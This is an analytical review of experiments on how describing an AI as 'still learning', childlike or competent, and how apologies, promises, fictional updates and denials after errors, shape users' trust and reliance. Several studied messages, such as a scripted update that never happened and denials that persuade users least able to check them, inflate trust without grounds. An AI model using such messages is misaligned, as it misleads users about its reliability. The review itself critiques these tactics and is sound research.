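The assumption that algorithms can't learn, which Reich and colleagues call "often faulty", is correct for many systems, at least while people are using them. Berger and colleagues distinguish systems that learn only before release from systems that keep learning afterwards. A system that learns only before release will repeat a mistake until its maker releases a new version, however often users complain. Its users would be right to expect the same error again, and persuading them otherwise would make their trust less well founded.

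### The word "learning" on its own

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested an explicit "learning" label, which needs no figures. The label was meant to emphasise that an algorithm's predictions become more precise over time. In five studies with 1,167 participants, people could choose an algorithm or take its advice in financial or healthcare tasks, and had incentives to do well. They used the algorithm more when it carried the label.

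Once the advice passed a certain accuracy threshold, use of the labelled algorithm rose more than use of the unlabelled one. A label that increased use only of good advice would help people, but this label also increased use overall. It doesn't indicate whether a system is above the threshold, and someone trying a new product has only the label to go on until they see results.

The call-centre figures give an estimate of the harm this could do. Participants gave the improving software 63.6% of the weight after its error had fallen to 4.5%. Suppose the word "learning" had persuaded them to give it that weight in the first round, when its error was 12.0%. The best weight then was 17%, and by the same formula, a weight of 63.6% would have produced an average error of about 7.9%. People who ignored the software would have had an error of 5.5%, and any weight above 35% would have left them worse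 off than having no adviser. The software was learning in round one as well as in round eight, so the label could have done this harm even though it was accurate.

Participants may take "learning" to mean that the system will improve, that it has already improved, or only that it uses machine learning, which can be true of a system that never changes after release. Some may take it as a sign of sophisticated technology. Comparing "learning" with no label can't show which of these meanings affected their responses. A better experiment would also include a flattering label that doesn't imply improvement, such as "advanced".

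Any label probably makes some difference. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, compared the words "algorithm" and "chatbot" in two preregistered studies. In the first, 115 people said whether they would prefer advice from a human or from AI systems with various names, both for predicting stock prices and for measuring romantic attraction. In the second, 568 people each received advice labelled with one of the names, and the researchers measured how much weight they gave it. People preferred "algorithm" to "chatbot" and were more likely to follow advice with that label, whether the task was objective or subjective.

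Neither "algorithm" nor "chatbot" indicates how accurate the advice is or whether it will improve. If calling a system an "algorithm" rather than a "chatbot" can increase reliance on it, then an increase from "learning" is weak evidence that people have understood a claim about improvement. Researchers who test "still learning" should therefore use the same noun in every group, since a "chatbot that is still learning" and an "algorithm with a fault" differ in both the noun and the description of the failure.

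Researchers tested the label "learning", which is also more favorable than the "still learning" that companies use. Said after a wrong answer, "still learning" admits that the system isn't good enough yet, as well as presenting it as able to learn. The admission could lower people's trust in the next answer, while the prospect of progress could raise it. Because these experiments tested only "learning", they don't show which effect is stronger.

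### What people learn over many rounds

Labels should matter less as users gain experience with an algorithm. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, followed people's use of algorithms over time. Participants penalised inaccurate algorithms heavily at first, but the penalty faded. A company that tells users its system is "still learning" and sees them return a few weeks later might therefore credit the phrase for a recovery that would have happened anyway, unless it compares them with users who received no explanation.

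Experience doesn't always lead people to the better adviser. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five preregistered studies with 1,351 participants. In the first study, participants tended to favour whichever option was better most of the time, even when it was worse on average.

A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead a user watching for improvement. One forecasting tool is off by 4% nine times out of ten and by 50% the tenth time, so its average error is 8.6%. Another is always off by 6%. A user who counts which tool is closer more often will prefer the first, despite its higher average error. If its maker describes it as "still learning", a run of nine good forecasts will look like the promised progress, even though the tool is no better than before. Berger and colleagues' smooth curve contained no such rare, large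 errors. The errors that companies explain by saying a tool is "still learning" are often rare and serious, like the painkiller dose, so users would find improvement much harder to see.

### The missing comparison

These experiments compare learning with not learning, or a label with no label. None of them describes the same failure as immaturity to one group and as a defect to another. That comparison matters because a company that doesn't describe its AI as "still learning" after a wrong answer will usually have to give another explanation.

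In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) report two studies with 1,199 participants. They examined how people judge identical mistakes by humans and algorithms, and whether it matters which of the two is the conventional choice for the task. This is fairly close to the question of this report, but their framing concerns the normal way of making a decision and doesn't explain why the algorithm failed.

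The call-centre task could be adapted to fill the gap. Every participant would see the same software make the same forecasts, including one that was 30% too low on a day with a promotion. A single sentence would follow:

| Group | Sentence after the failure |
|---|---|
| Immaturity | "The software is still learning how to forecast promotion days." |
| Defect | "The software has a fault in how it forecasts promotion days." |
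| No explanation | "The software's forecast was too low on this promotion day." |

All three sentences mention promotion days because people may otherwise read a defect as a narrow problem and immaturity as a general one. None includes a promise of repair, because promises to improve have effects of their own.

The first measurement would come before participants saw any more results. With the software's advice, they would make two paid forecasts, one for a promotion day and one for an ordinary day. All of them would have the same evidence, so a sensible participant would give the advice less weight than before on the promotion day and about the same weight on the ordinary day. If the immaturity group gave the advice more weight than the defect group did on the promotion day, the phrase "still learning" would have increased reliance on the kind of advice that had just failed. If the immaturity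 group gave it less weight than the defect group did on the ordinary day, the phrase would have made participants doubt sound advice.

After that, the software's errors on promotion days would gradually fall for half of each group and stay the same for the other half. Weiner's theory suggests that people who read "still learning" will expect improvement and give the software another chance sooner. That would be useful where the errors fell, since people who had given up would miss the better advice. Where they didn't fall, the researchers could count how many failures it took before people stopped waiting. A month later, participants would return and choose between the software and their own forecasts, which would show whether anyone remembered the explanation.

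Such an experiment would need many more people than Berger and colleagues had. In the study by Bogert and colleagues, attributing advice to an algorithm instead of a crowd changed the weight people gave it by about 0.11, which is a reasonable guess for the effect of a single sentence. If individual weights varied as much as they did in the call-centre experiment, researchers would need roughly 640 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Three sentences and two versions of the later record would make six groups, or more than 3,800 people. Asking each person for several paid forecasts of each kind would reduce the number, because averages vary less than single answers.

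## Experiments on what users are told before a system fails

Calling an AI "experimental" or "still learning" before it has made any mistakes may make it seem worse (assimilation), or better if it then exceeds people's expectations (contrast). Researchers have tested which happens by giving people different descriptions of the same AI system.

### A travel agent modelled on a toddler

*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest early test of childlike descriptions. Participants planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by messaging what they thought was a chatbot. They were actually messaging one of five customer-support workers, who looked up hotels and flights in a database and replied in neutral language. The workers didn't know how the researchers had described the bot to each participant.

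In the first experiment, most of the 140 participants read beforehand that the bot was "modeled after" one of four characters. The researchers had picked the characters by asking other people how competent and how warm (good-natured and sincere) a bot modeled after each one would be.

| | Warmer | Colder |
|---|---|---|
| **More competent** | Trained professional travel assistant | Shrewd travel executive |
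| **Less competent** | Toddler | Inexperienced teenager |

A fifth group read no description. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5, were:

| Rating | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to adopt the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Desire to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

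People who had expected less of the bot liked it more. Given how much individual ratings varied, the true gap in intention to adopt it is plausibly between 0.4 and 1.3 points. A word-count analysis found no significant differences in the kinds of words used in the conversations, so the descriptions probably changed how people judged the service rather than the service they received.

Participants were more willing to cooperate with the warmer characters (4.23 compared with 3.85) and spent about four minutes longer with them, but warmth made no significant difference to usability or adoption.

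The usability ratings show a strong contrast effect. In the earlier formula for how expectations affect ratings, where a negative k means contrast, they give:

k = (4.02 − 3.58) / (2.41 − 3.10) = −0.64

The same formula puts the bot's performance at about 3.4, better than either group expected. Even people who had expected a professional or an executive rated the bot higher after using it. Both groups were therefore pleasantly surprised, one more than the other, so the experiment can't show how people react when a system does worse than its description.

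A second experiment, with 120 people, tested competence in finer steps. The characters, from least to most competent, were a toddler, a middle schooler, a young student, a recent graduate and a trained professional. Only the toddler substantially increased intention to adopt, which averaged 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the professional.

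In cooperation ratings, the toddler again came first (4.50), but the middle schooler came last (3.52), behind the recent graduate (3.95). If people simply preferred bots with more modest descriptions, the middle schooler should have come second. Each group had only about 20 people, so this could be chance, but it could also mean that people are especially fond of toddlers. The first experiment is better evidence of a general advantage for modest descriptions, because the teenager made up half of its low-competence condition.

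### Attracting users and keeping them

Participants in these experiments had to use whichever bot they were given. In a third study, 80 new people each read one of the original four descriptions and rated how likely they would be to try the system. Ratings averaged 2.95 for the competent characters and 1.50 for the less competent ones. The professional averaged 3.35 and the toddler 1.63.

These 80 people also rated how likely they would be to cooperate with the AI and to tolerate its errors. The combined score was 2.80 for the competent characters and 1.58 for the others. Khadpe and colleagues asked directly about tolerating errors only here, and the answers don't support the idea that a modest description makes people more willing in advance to tolerate errors.

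Companies therefore face a trade-off, because the description that pleases people who use the product puts others off trying it. Khadpe and colleagues suggest advertising the system as competent, then lowering expectations once the conversation starts. Their sample message includes the words "I'm still learning", but they didn't test it. The tactic might keep more customers, but it could hurt the company's reputation for honesty. Someone who picked a product because it was advertised as a professional could reasonably feel misled if they were then told it was still learning.

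Chatbot companies were already advertising their products as fairly competent. When 50 people rated the published descriptions of five well-known social chatbots, they placed the chatbots' competence between that of a "recent graduate" and a "trained professional".

### From low expectations to actual errors

The hidden workers performed at human level, and the researchers scripted no failures. The bot's main shortcoming was that it sometimes lacked a piece of information and had to apologise. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving of mistakes by systems they expect to be competent, but participants in their experiments saw few mistakes. They list failed tasks and less capable agents as subjects for future research.

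Calling a bot a toddler suggests warmth and the capacity to improve, as well as low competence. In the preliminary ratings, people thought a toddler-like bot would be warmer than a teenager-like one (3.36, compared with 2.65). Warmth can't fully explain the toddler's success, because the professional was rated warmer still, at 3.62. To test whether the expectation of improvement matters, researchers could compare the toddler with a character who is equally incompetent but unlikely to improve, such as a careless clerk. If people were just as happy with the clerk, low expectations would explain the result without any added effect from immaturity.

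In *Robot Errors in Proximate HRI*, Washburn, Riek and colleagues had 35 people hang a banner with a mobile robot that made errors. They first described the robot's abilities to each person as either low or high. People given low expectations came to see the robot as more reliable and to trust it more. Those given high expectations came to see it as less reliable, but their trust didn't change. The low-expectation group's trust also recovered more after the robot's first error.

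This supports the idea that a modest description helps when a system fails, but the study was small, and people who begin with low trust have more room to gain it. Participants could also see the robot drop or misplace something. Users of a medical chatbot often can't tell that an answer is wrong, so they may never get the evidence they would need to raise or lower their initial low expectations.

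### Describing an AI as competent

*Building Trust in AI* (Gonzalez, Amo and Das Smith, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Working adults read scenarios in which they relied on an AI for decisions at work. Some read that the AI was highly competent, and others read a neutral description. They then learned that it had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. Describing the AI as highly competent raised people's trust and their intention to act on its output.

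According to the University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), the study's more than 300 participants were more forgiving of minor errors when they had read that the AI was competent. After a major error, trust fell sharply regardless of the description. Das Smith said that "no amount of positive framing can recover it", but this claim is broader than the experiment supports, because the experiment tested one favourable description and no apology or repair. The announcement gives no figures for how much the description softened the reaction to minor errors.

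The two sets of results may be compatible. Participants in the Buffalo study never used the AI, so the description was much of what they knew about it. People in Khadpe and colleagues' third study hadn't used the bot either, and they also preferred competence. The preference reversed only among people who had used the bot and found it better than they had expected.

Khadpe and colleagues compared competent characters with less competent ones, while Gonzalez and colleagues compared a competent AI with a neutral one. Neither study shows how people react when an AI labeled "still learning" gives a wrong answer.

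Other research links competence to trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising competence from the lowest to the highest level increased trust about four times as much as the same change in warmth. *From tools to thieves* (2025) analysed the metaphors the public uses for AI. People whose metaphors suggested warmth and competence, such as "assistant" or "teacher", trusted AI more and were more willing to adopt it. They may have chosen these metaphors because they already trusted it.

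### Why a serious error can outweigh a description

A simple calculation shows how a flattering description could soften a minor error but not a major one. Suppose a user thinks an AI is either good, with minor errors in 5% of its answers, or poor, with minor errors in 30%. A neutral description leaves the user thinking these are equally likely. A flattering one raises the chance that the AI is good to 80%. If the first answer contains a minor error, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives these chances that the AI is good:

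flattering description: (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 40%

neutral description: (0.50 × 0.05) / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 14%

After the error, the user who read the flattering description still trusts the AI more than the other user does, and so looks more forgiving. Yet this user's confidence fell by 40 percentage points, while the other's fell by 36. Whether a description seems to soften the effect of an error can therefore depend on whether researchers measure the trust that remains or the trust lost.

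Suppose that good systems make major errors in 0.1% of answers and poor ones in 5%. After one major error, the chance that the AI is good is 7% with the flattering description and 2% with the neutral one. The description makes little difference after a major error because a poor system is 50 times as likely as a good one to make such an error, compared with only six times as likely to make a minor one.

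All this assumes that the description is informative. If companies call every product competent, the word shouldn't raise anyone's confidence, and the user who still gives the AI a 40% chance of being good is too optimistic.

Serious consequences also don't always mean that a system is poor. The painkiller dose that put a man with weak kidneys in hospital would have been fine for most people. High stakes still justify more caution. At the earlier cost of $3 per check, checking is worthwhile above a 6% error rate if a wrong answer costs $50, but above 0.06% if it costs $5,000. At the higher stakes, users should check the answers of almost any system, whether its maker calls it "competent" or "still learning".

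### Which errors damage trust most

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the severity of an error affects trust when the system's record stays the same. In the experiment, 364 people worked with an AI that flagged dangerous images. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw 14 images, and the AI either made no errors or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had rated how severe each false alarm would be.

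Trust averaged 3.03 out of 5 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one".

The timing of the error mattered, even though everyone who saw an error saw exactly one. People who saw it at the start then watched 13 correct classifications, and some wrote that their first impression had improved, while those who saw it at the end went straight to the questionnaire. A company that surveys its users just after a failure could get a much worse result than one that waits, even if neither has said anything or fixed the system.

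The findings about particular combinations are less certain. Freel and colleagues divided participants among 16 groups of about 23, and the averages for severity included people who saw no errors. When the researchers excluded those people, severity and timing each still had a statistically significant effect, but the extra damage from a severe error at the end fell just short of significance.

Comparisons between individual groups were significant only for the military role. Compared with no errors, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 points in the social media role. The study found no significant overall difference between the roles, so it doesn't establish that people are less forgiving in military settings. It also tested only false alarms, and people may react differently to a missed threat.

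Freel and colleagues didn't vary how they described the AI, so their results show only that severity matters. The evidence that severity limits the effect of a description comes mainly from the Buffalo study. That limit probably applies to immaturity framing too. Describing a chatbot as "still learning" might excuse a bad restaurant tip, but it would probably do little to calm someone the chatbot had put in hospital.

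### Children learn easy things first

Calling an AI a toddler also suggests which mistakes to expect. Children usually master easy tasks before hard ones, so a child who can do algebra can almost certainly count. AI models often don't fit this pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes their abilities as "jagged" because they do well on difficult tests but fail some basic tasks.

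AI models' errors are hard to anticipate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that AI models lack some of the abilities behind human performance, and that this makes people's intuitions about how a model will do from one task to the next "dramatically off the mark".

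In their diagram experiment, Anthis and colleagues had people bid for the use of an AI after watching it make errors. Half the participants saw errors in the simplest diagrams, and half saw them in the most complex ones. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to alarm people more, as they should if people judge AI as they judge children. Average bids were 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, not a significant difference. A gap of 5 cents, the smallest the researchers considered meaningful, is also unlikely given the precision of the experiment.

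Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange errors if the pattern is clear. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then read a summary of the results, so they could easily notice where the AI failed. Real users get easy and hard tasks in no particular order and often don't learn which answers were wrong.

Averaging bids over all the diagrams can also hide sensible behaviour. Someone who noticed that the AI failed only on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, but their average bid could be the same as that of someone who noticed the reverse and bid accordingly.

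Errors on easy tasks may matter more than errors on hard ones. They lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be slightly more. Among participants who saw five errors, those who rarely or never read about AI also bid less when the errors were on easy tasks. That result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found clearer evidence that people apply human standards of difficulty to AI. They asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, would solve school maths problems, and 222 people to predict the same for a randomly chosen human. ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard humans found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder ones, though the effect was about half as strong as in the predictions for humans. They also lost more confidence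 in ChatGPT after it failed a problem that humans find easy than after it failed a harder one.

In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents failed answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but only some were mistakes that a reasonable person might make. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get an answer about where to install one, which is a more reasonable mistake, or an answer about baby food, which is a stranger one. After seeing the more reasonable mistakes, 49% of the parents asked for a link to the chatbot instead of articles, compared with 39% after seeing the stranger ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange mistakes put parents off a generally good system.

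Presenting an AI as human can make this kind of reasoning more common. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI for solving maths problems, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best plan was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. With ten problems of each type, this would average 14.4 correct answers, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything.

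About half the participants saw an AI that had a name and whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The rest saw a plain "black box". At the end, 34% of the first group chose the AI for every problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group. Only 55% of the first group found the best plan, compared with 73% of the black-box group. People who thought of the AI as human-like seem to have inferred that anything good at hard maths must be good at easy maths too.

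Nobody in these experiments read that the AI was like a child, so it is uncertain whether calling an AI a "toddler" or "still learning" has the same effect as giving it a name and a typing animation. If it does, it could mislead users. Someone who sees a chatbot fail a simple sum may stop using it for difficult work that it does well, while a user who sees it explain a complicated drug interaction may trust it with an ordinary painkiller dose, assuming it must have learned the easy part first.

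## Experiments on apologies, promises and updates after a failure

Companies also call a system "still learning" after it has made a mistake, when the user wants to know whether to expect another. Researchers who study trust repair have tested a similar phrase, the promise "I will do better". Either phrase is an admission that the system fell short and a suggestion that it will improve. The usual alternatives differ in what they imply about the next answer.

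| Response | Typical message | What it implies about the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "I will do better" | It will improve, but perhaps not yet |
| Update | "My model is now a newer version" | It has already improved |
| Apology | "I'm sorry" | Nothing |
| Explanation | "I didn't account for the time zone" | It depends on the cause |
| Denial | "My answer was correct" | It will be as good as before |

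A promise to improve, made after a failure, describes the system as still immature. An update is closer to describing the failure as a defect, but one the maker has already repaired. An explanation can use any of the four framings, and an apology alone uses none because it gives no cause.

### An update that never took place

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared an apology, a denial, a promise and an update with no response. They asked 300 people to judge whether an AI had correctly identified 30 images, shapes for half the participants and animals for the rest. Half the images were familiar, such as a circle or a horse, so participants could easily see when the AI was wrong. The others showed invented shapes or little-known animals such as the markhor, a wild goat, so participants had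 to decide whether to believe the AI. They never learned the right answers for these images.

In every group, the simulated AI got 80% of the first ten images right, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each set. The errors in the second set lowered average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 in the shape task and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task.

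Before the last ten images, one group got no message. The other four read a message from the AI that acknowledged their loss of trust, gave one of the four responses and expressed hope that they could trust it again. People in the update group also waited six seconds for the supposed update.

Pareek and colleagues adjusted the final trust ratings for each person's earlier ones. Their comparisons imply these differences from the group that got no message, in points on the seven-point scale:

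| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the update did clearly better than silence. The promise made almost no difference. The apology did significantly better than the denial in both tasks, but its lead over silence could be due to chance, as could the difference between silence and the denial.

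Average trust was higher after the update message than after the first ten images. But the significance tests compare the messages with one another, so they don't establish how far trust rose above its starting level.

The rise in accuracy was real, but the update was fictional because there was no model to update. Every group saw the same recovery from 20% to 80%, so the system improved as much after promising to improve as it did after claiming an update. The experiment shows that people trusted the system more if it claimed that a technical change had already happened. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, appear to cite it as evidence that demonstrating improvement is more persuasive than promising it, but it can't show this because all the groups saw the same demonstration.

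The AI was as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so it was reasonable for trust to return to its initial level. The rise above that level is harder to justify. People might reasonably give a developer extra credit for finding and repairing faults, but no developer had done so here.

A genuine update gives users a reason to disregard old errors. Of all 30 answers, 18 were right, or 60%. If the maker had replaced the model before the last ten, those ten would be the better guide, and eight of them were right. But if a maker announces an update that changes nothing, users who reason this way will disregard their best evidence of how often the system fails. An extension of the experiment could measure this harm by keeping accuracy at 20% for half of each group and counting how many wrong answers people accepted.

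Pareek and colleagues recorded whether participants accepted each answer, but they compared the messages only by their effect on trust, not on appropriate reliance. The odds that participants accepted the AI's name for an unfamiliar image were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly. Over the whole session, however, their decisions about unfamiliar images were right only 49.8% of the time for shapes and 49.2% for animals, which is no better than chance. If the AI was as accurate on those images as it was overall, participants would have been right 60% of the time by accepting every answer.

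Participants' comments suggest why the promise had so little effect. One trusted the AI more because "it seemed like it was learning". Another distrusted it because "I assumed it was doing its best already". A promise helps only if people believe the system can change, and participants disagreed about that. Pareek and colleagues suggest that the update also implied a cause for the errors, such as a faulty algorithm, and made the AI seem less deceptive. In Weiner's terms, both messages describe a temporary cause, but only the update says the cause has gone.

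### Promises and the next mistake

The promise in that experiment came true, but real systems often fail again. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) tested what happens when they do. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's announcement of the study, *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise.

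None of the robot's responses fully restored people's ratings of its trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises had similar effects after repeated mistakes, while denials consistently did worst. The first three restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief that it was capable or had integrity. Preliminary results from *Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, a study of self-driving ground vehicles, show the same pattern for promises, which had only a marginal effect on overall trustworthiness.

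If these results apply to chatbots, calling one "still learning" may do more to make the company seem well-meaning than to restore confidence in the product. The phrase is supposed to describe the product's ability, and promises failed to repair people's belief in that ability.

Esterwood told the university that researchers need to develop more effective repair strategies. But incomplete recovery of trust may be good for users. Three failures are evidence about a robot's ability, and a message that cancelled their effect on trust would leave that trust less well founded. The experiment measured perceived trustworthiness, so it can't show whether people relied on the robot too much or too little afterwards. Esterwood also said that a robot should master a task before it tries to repair trust, which would make the repair easier to justify.

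Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, ran an online study of repeated failures in which a robot's words didn't match its non-verbal signals. Trust in the robot fell significantly more when it made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, write that the same study also found that a broken promise reduced trust more than no response did. Nesset and colleagues' own summary mentions only the comparison with an apology, so the evidence that silence is better than a broken promise is second-hand. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karli and others in which a robot's promise raised trust more than a simple explanation did. The findings are compatible if a promise raises expectations, which increases trust until the next failure but makes that failure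 more disappointing.

A promise can also look broken when the maker has kept it. Suppose a chatbot's maker promises improvement and then halves its error rate from 10% to 5%. The chance that a user gets at least one wrong answer in the next 20 is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Almost two thirds of users would see another error within 20 answers of reading "I will do better", even though the chatbot had become much better. Without the improvement, 88% would have seen one. Few users could tell from those 20 answers whether the maker had kept its promise. Researchers who script another failure after a promise measure how people react to that failure, but a single failure wouldn't prove that a real system had stayed the same.

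In these experiments, the promise usually comes from the machine. If a chatbot can't change between releases, only its maker can keep that promise, by testing and releasing a better version. One participant in Pareek and colleagues' study dismissed the AI's promise as inauthentic because it came from a machine. People might take the same words more seriously from a company, particularly one that gave a date and a measure of success, but none of these experiments compared the two.

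### Apologies, explanations and denials

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three earlier robot studies in which an apology repaired trust and three in which it didn't. Differences between participants may explain some of the disagreement. According to their experiment's abstract on CPS-VO, a research website, 100 people saw a robot violate their trust three times. Participants' attitudes affected how well the robot's attempts to repair trust worked, and this effect was stronger for promises than for apologies, denials or explanations.

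Like promises, apologies may improve people's view of the relationship more than their view of the machine's competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. The robot delivered bricks for a wall in one task and counted the bricks left in storage in the other. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People recovered 44% of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

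Most of the recovery in trust appeared in answers to questions about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. Naderi and colleagues gave every participant the same kind of apology, so they can't show how much trust would have returned without one. Trust sometimes grows with familiarity alone. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study in which people came to trust a robot more over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same.

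Naderi and colleagues also asked people whether they would give the robot the job again, which brings their study closer to measuring reliance. But willingness to delegate is appropriate only if the robot is likely to succeed, and a sad face or a request for a second chance doesn't indicate whether it will.

TU Dortmund, a German university, reports an online study in which 261 people dealt with conversational agents that failed. Human-like responses, such as apologies and follow-up questions, restored trust about as well as technical explanations did, but significantly more people went on using the agent after an explanation. Trust ratings alone would not have shown this difference. More use isn't necessarily better, though, because a good explanation of a serious limitation should persuade some people to stop.

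Denial is not always the worst way to repair trust after a failure. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), participants could send a delivery robot off on its own or control it by hand while they dealt with another task. The researchers inferred participants' trust from these choices using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating a state that can't be observed directly. The model estimates the chance of losing trust separately from the chance of regaining it.

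Mangalindan and colleagues found that denial was the best way to prevent a loss of trust after a robot's failure, while long explanations were the best way to repair it. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that 20% of trusting users lose their trust after a denial, compared with 40% after a long explanation. Among distrustful users, 10% regain their trust after a denial, compared with 30% after a long explanation.

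This result may differ from Pareek and colleagues' because their participants could easily check the denial. Anyone who had just watched the AI call a rectangle a circle knew that it was wrong, and one participant wrote that the denial made it "appear deceptive". People may find it harder to judge why a delivery failed. If so, denial works best on people who are least able to tell whether it is true. The delivery study measured reliance, since people chose whether to use the robot, but a denial that keeps them using it helps them only if the robot wasn't at fault.

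### Which apology people prefer

In *Who's Sorry Now*, 162 people read three conversations between a chatbot and a user called Alice. In one, the chatbot got the time of her reservation wrong. In another, it invented a research article, and in the third, it suggested nursing or teaching when she might have liked engineering. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. A *rote* apology was only "I'm sorry", an *empathic* one described how the mistake could affect Alice, and an *explanatory* one gave a cause. The chatbot gave the same good answer after whichever apology they chose.

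Participants preferred explanations overall, but their preference varied with the mistake. For the reservation, they clearly preferred an explanation to both alternatives. For the biased career advice, they preferred empathy. For the invented article, no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The explanations also described different kinds of cause. The chatbot said it got the reservation time wrong because it had overlooked a time zone, a specific mistake it had now corrected. It said it invented the article because it produced text from patterns in its training data without checking it. That cause would still be present when Alice asked her next question. It blamed the career advice on stereotypes in the training data, which would also remain.

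People therefore clearly preferred an explanation only when it described a problem that was over. The explanation of the invented article was more useful to someone deciding whether to check the next citation, but people did not clearly prefer it. Both the mistakes and the explanations differed, so the study can't show which caused the difference in preference. Of those who rejected an explanatory apology, about 12% thought it made excuses or shifted the blame.

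These choices measure what people like to read, not whether they trust or rely on the AI. Alice also noticed every mistake and got a good answer straight after the apology. The man with the painkiller dose didn't notice the mistake in time, and an explanation he liked would not have given him the right dose.

### Expecting improvement without a promise

None of the apologies in *Who's Sorry Now* said that the chatbot would improve, but some participants believed that AI could learn or get better. When participants explained their reactions in their own words, this belief appeared in 10.26% of responses to the wrong reservation time and 14.43% of responses to the invented article. The researchers list no such responses for the biased advice. On a separate question about chatbots' mental abilities, 15.29% of answers described AI as improving or evolving.

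Respondents had just said whether they would trust the chatbot's next answer, which may have made them think about the future. But nobody had suggested to them that the chatbot was learning. More of them may have believed this without mentioning it, so these percentages probably understate the true share.

One participant thought the reservation mistake should be "enough for the AI to learn" not to repeat it. But a chatbot whose training ends before release may remember one user's correction for the rest of the conversation and still make the same mistake with another user.

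Other reactions were more useful for deciding what to do next. After the invented article, 15.46% of responses mentioned using the chatbot differently, about the same share as expressed a belief in improvement. Another 20.10% made future trust depend on the chatbot's performance. Participants were less willing to trust the next answer after the invented article or the biased advice than after the wrong reservation time, although the three mistakes made them about equally angry.

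A group that gets no explanation is therefore not a neutral comparison for tests of immaturity framing. Some people in that group will already have assumed that the chatbot is still learning, and being told so may have little further effect on such people. A small average difference between the groups could therefore hide a larger effect on people who had assumed that the chatbot would stay the same.

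### Systems that notice their own mistakes

A system that corrects its own mistake gives users more information for judging it than one that promises to improve. Sen and Lee tested self-correction with Drew, a social chatbot that made small talk with 120 people and, during the conversation, made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a third of the participants got a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry and a third from a web page. They then rated Drew from 1 to 7.

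| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections reduced belief in the false claims about equally. The corrections were true, so this change was warranted. Among people whom Drew corrected, those who felt closer to the chatbot changed their minds more. There was no such link when the correction came from elsewhere.

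Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. But they measured credibility only at the end and had no group that received no correction, so they can't tell whether self-correction preserved Drew's credibility or raised it, or whether the other corrections lowered it or left it unchanged. The reported test statistics also imply that these comparisons covered only 102 of the 120 people.

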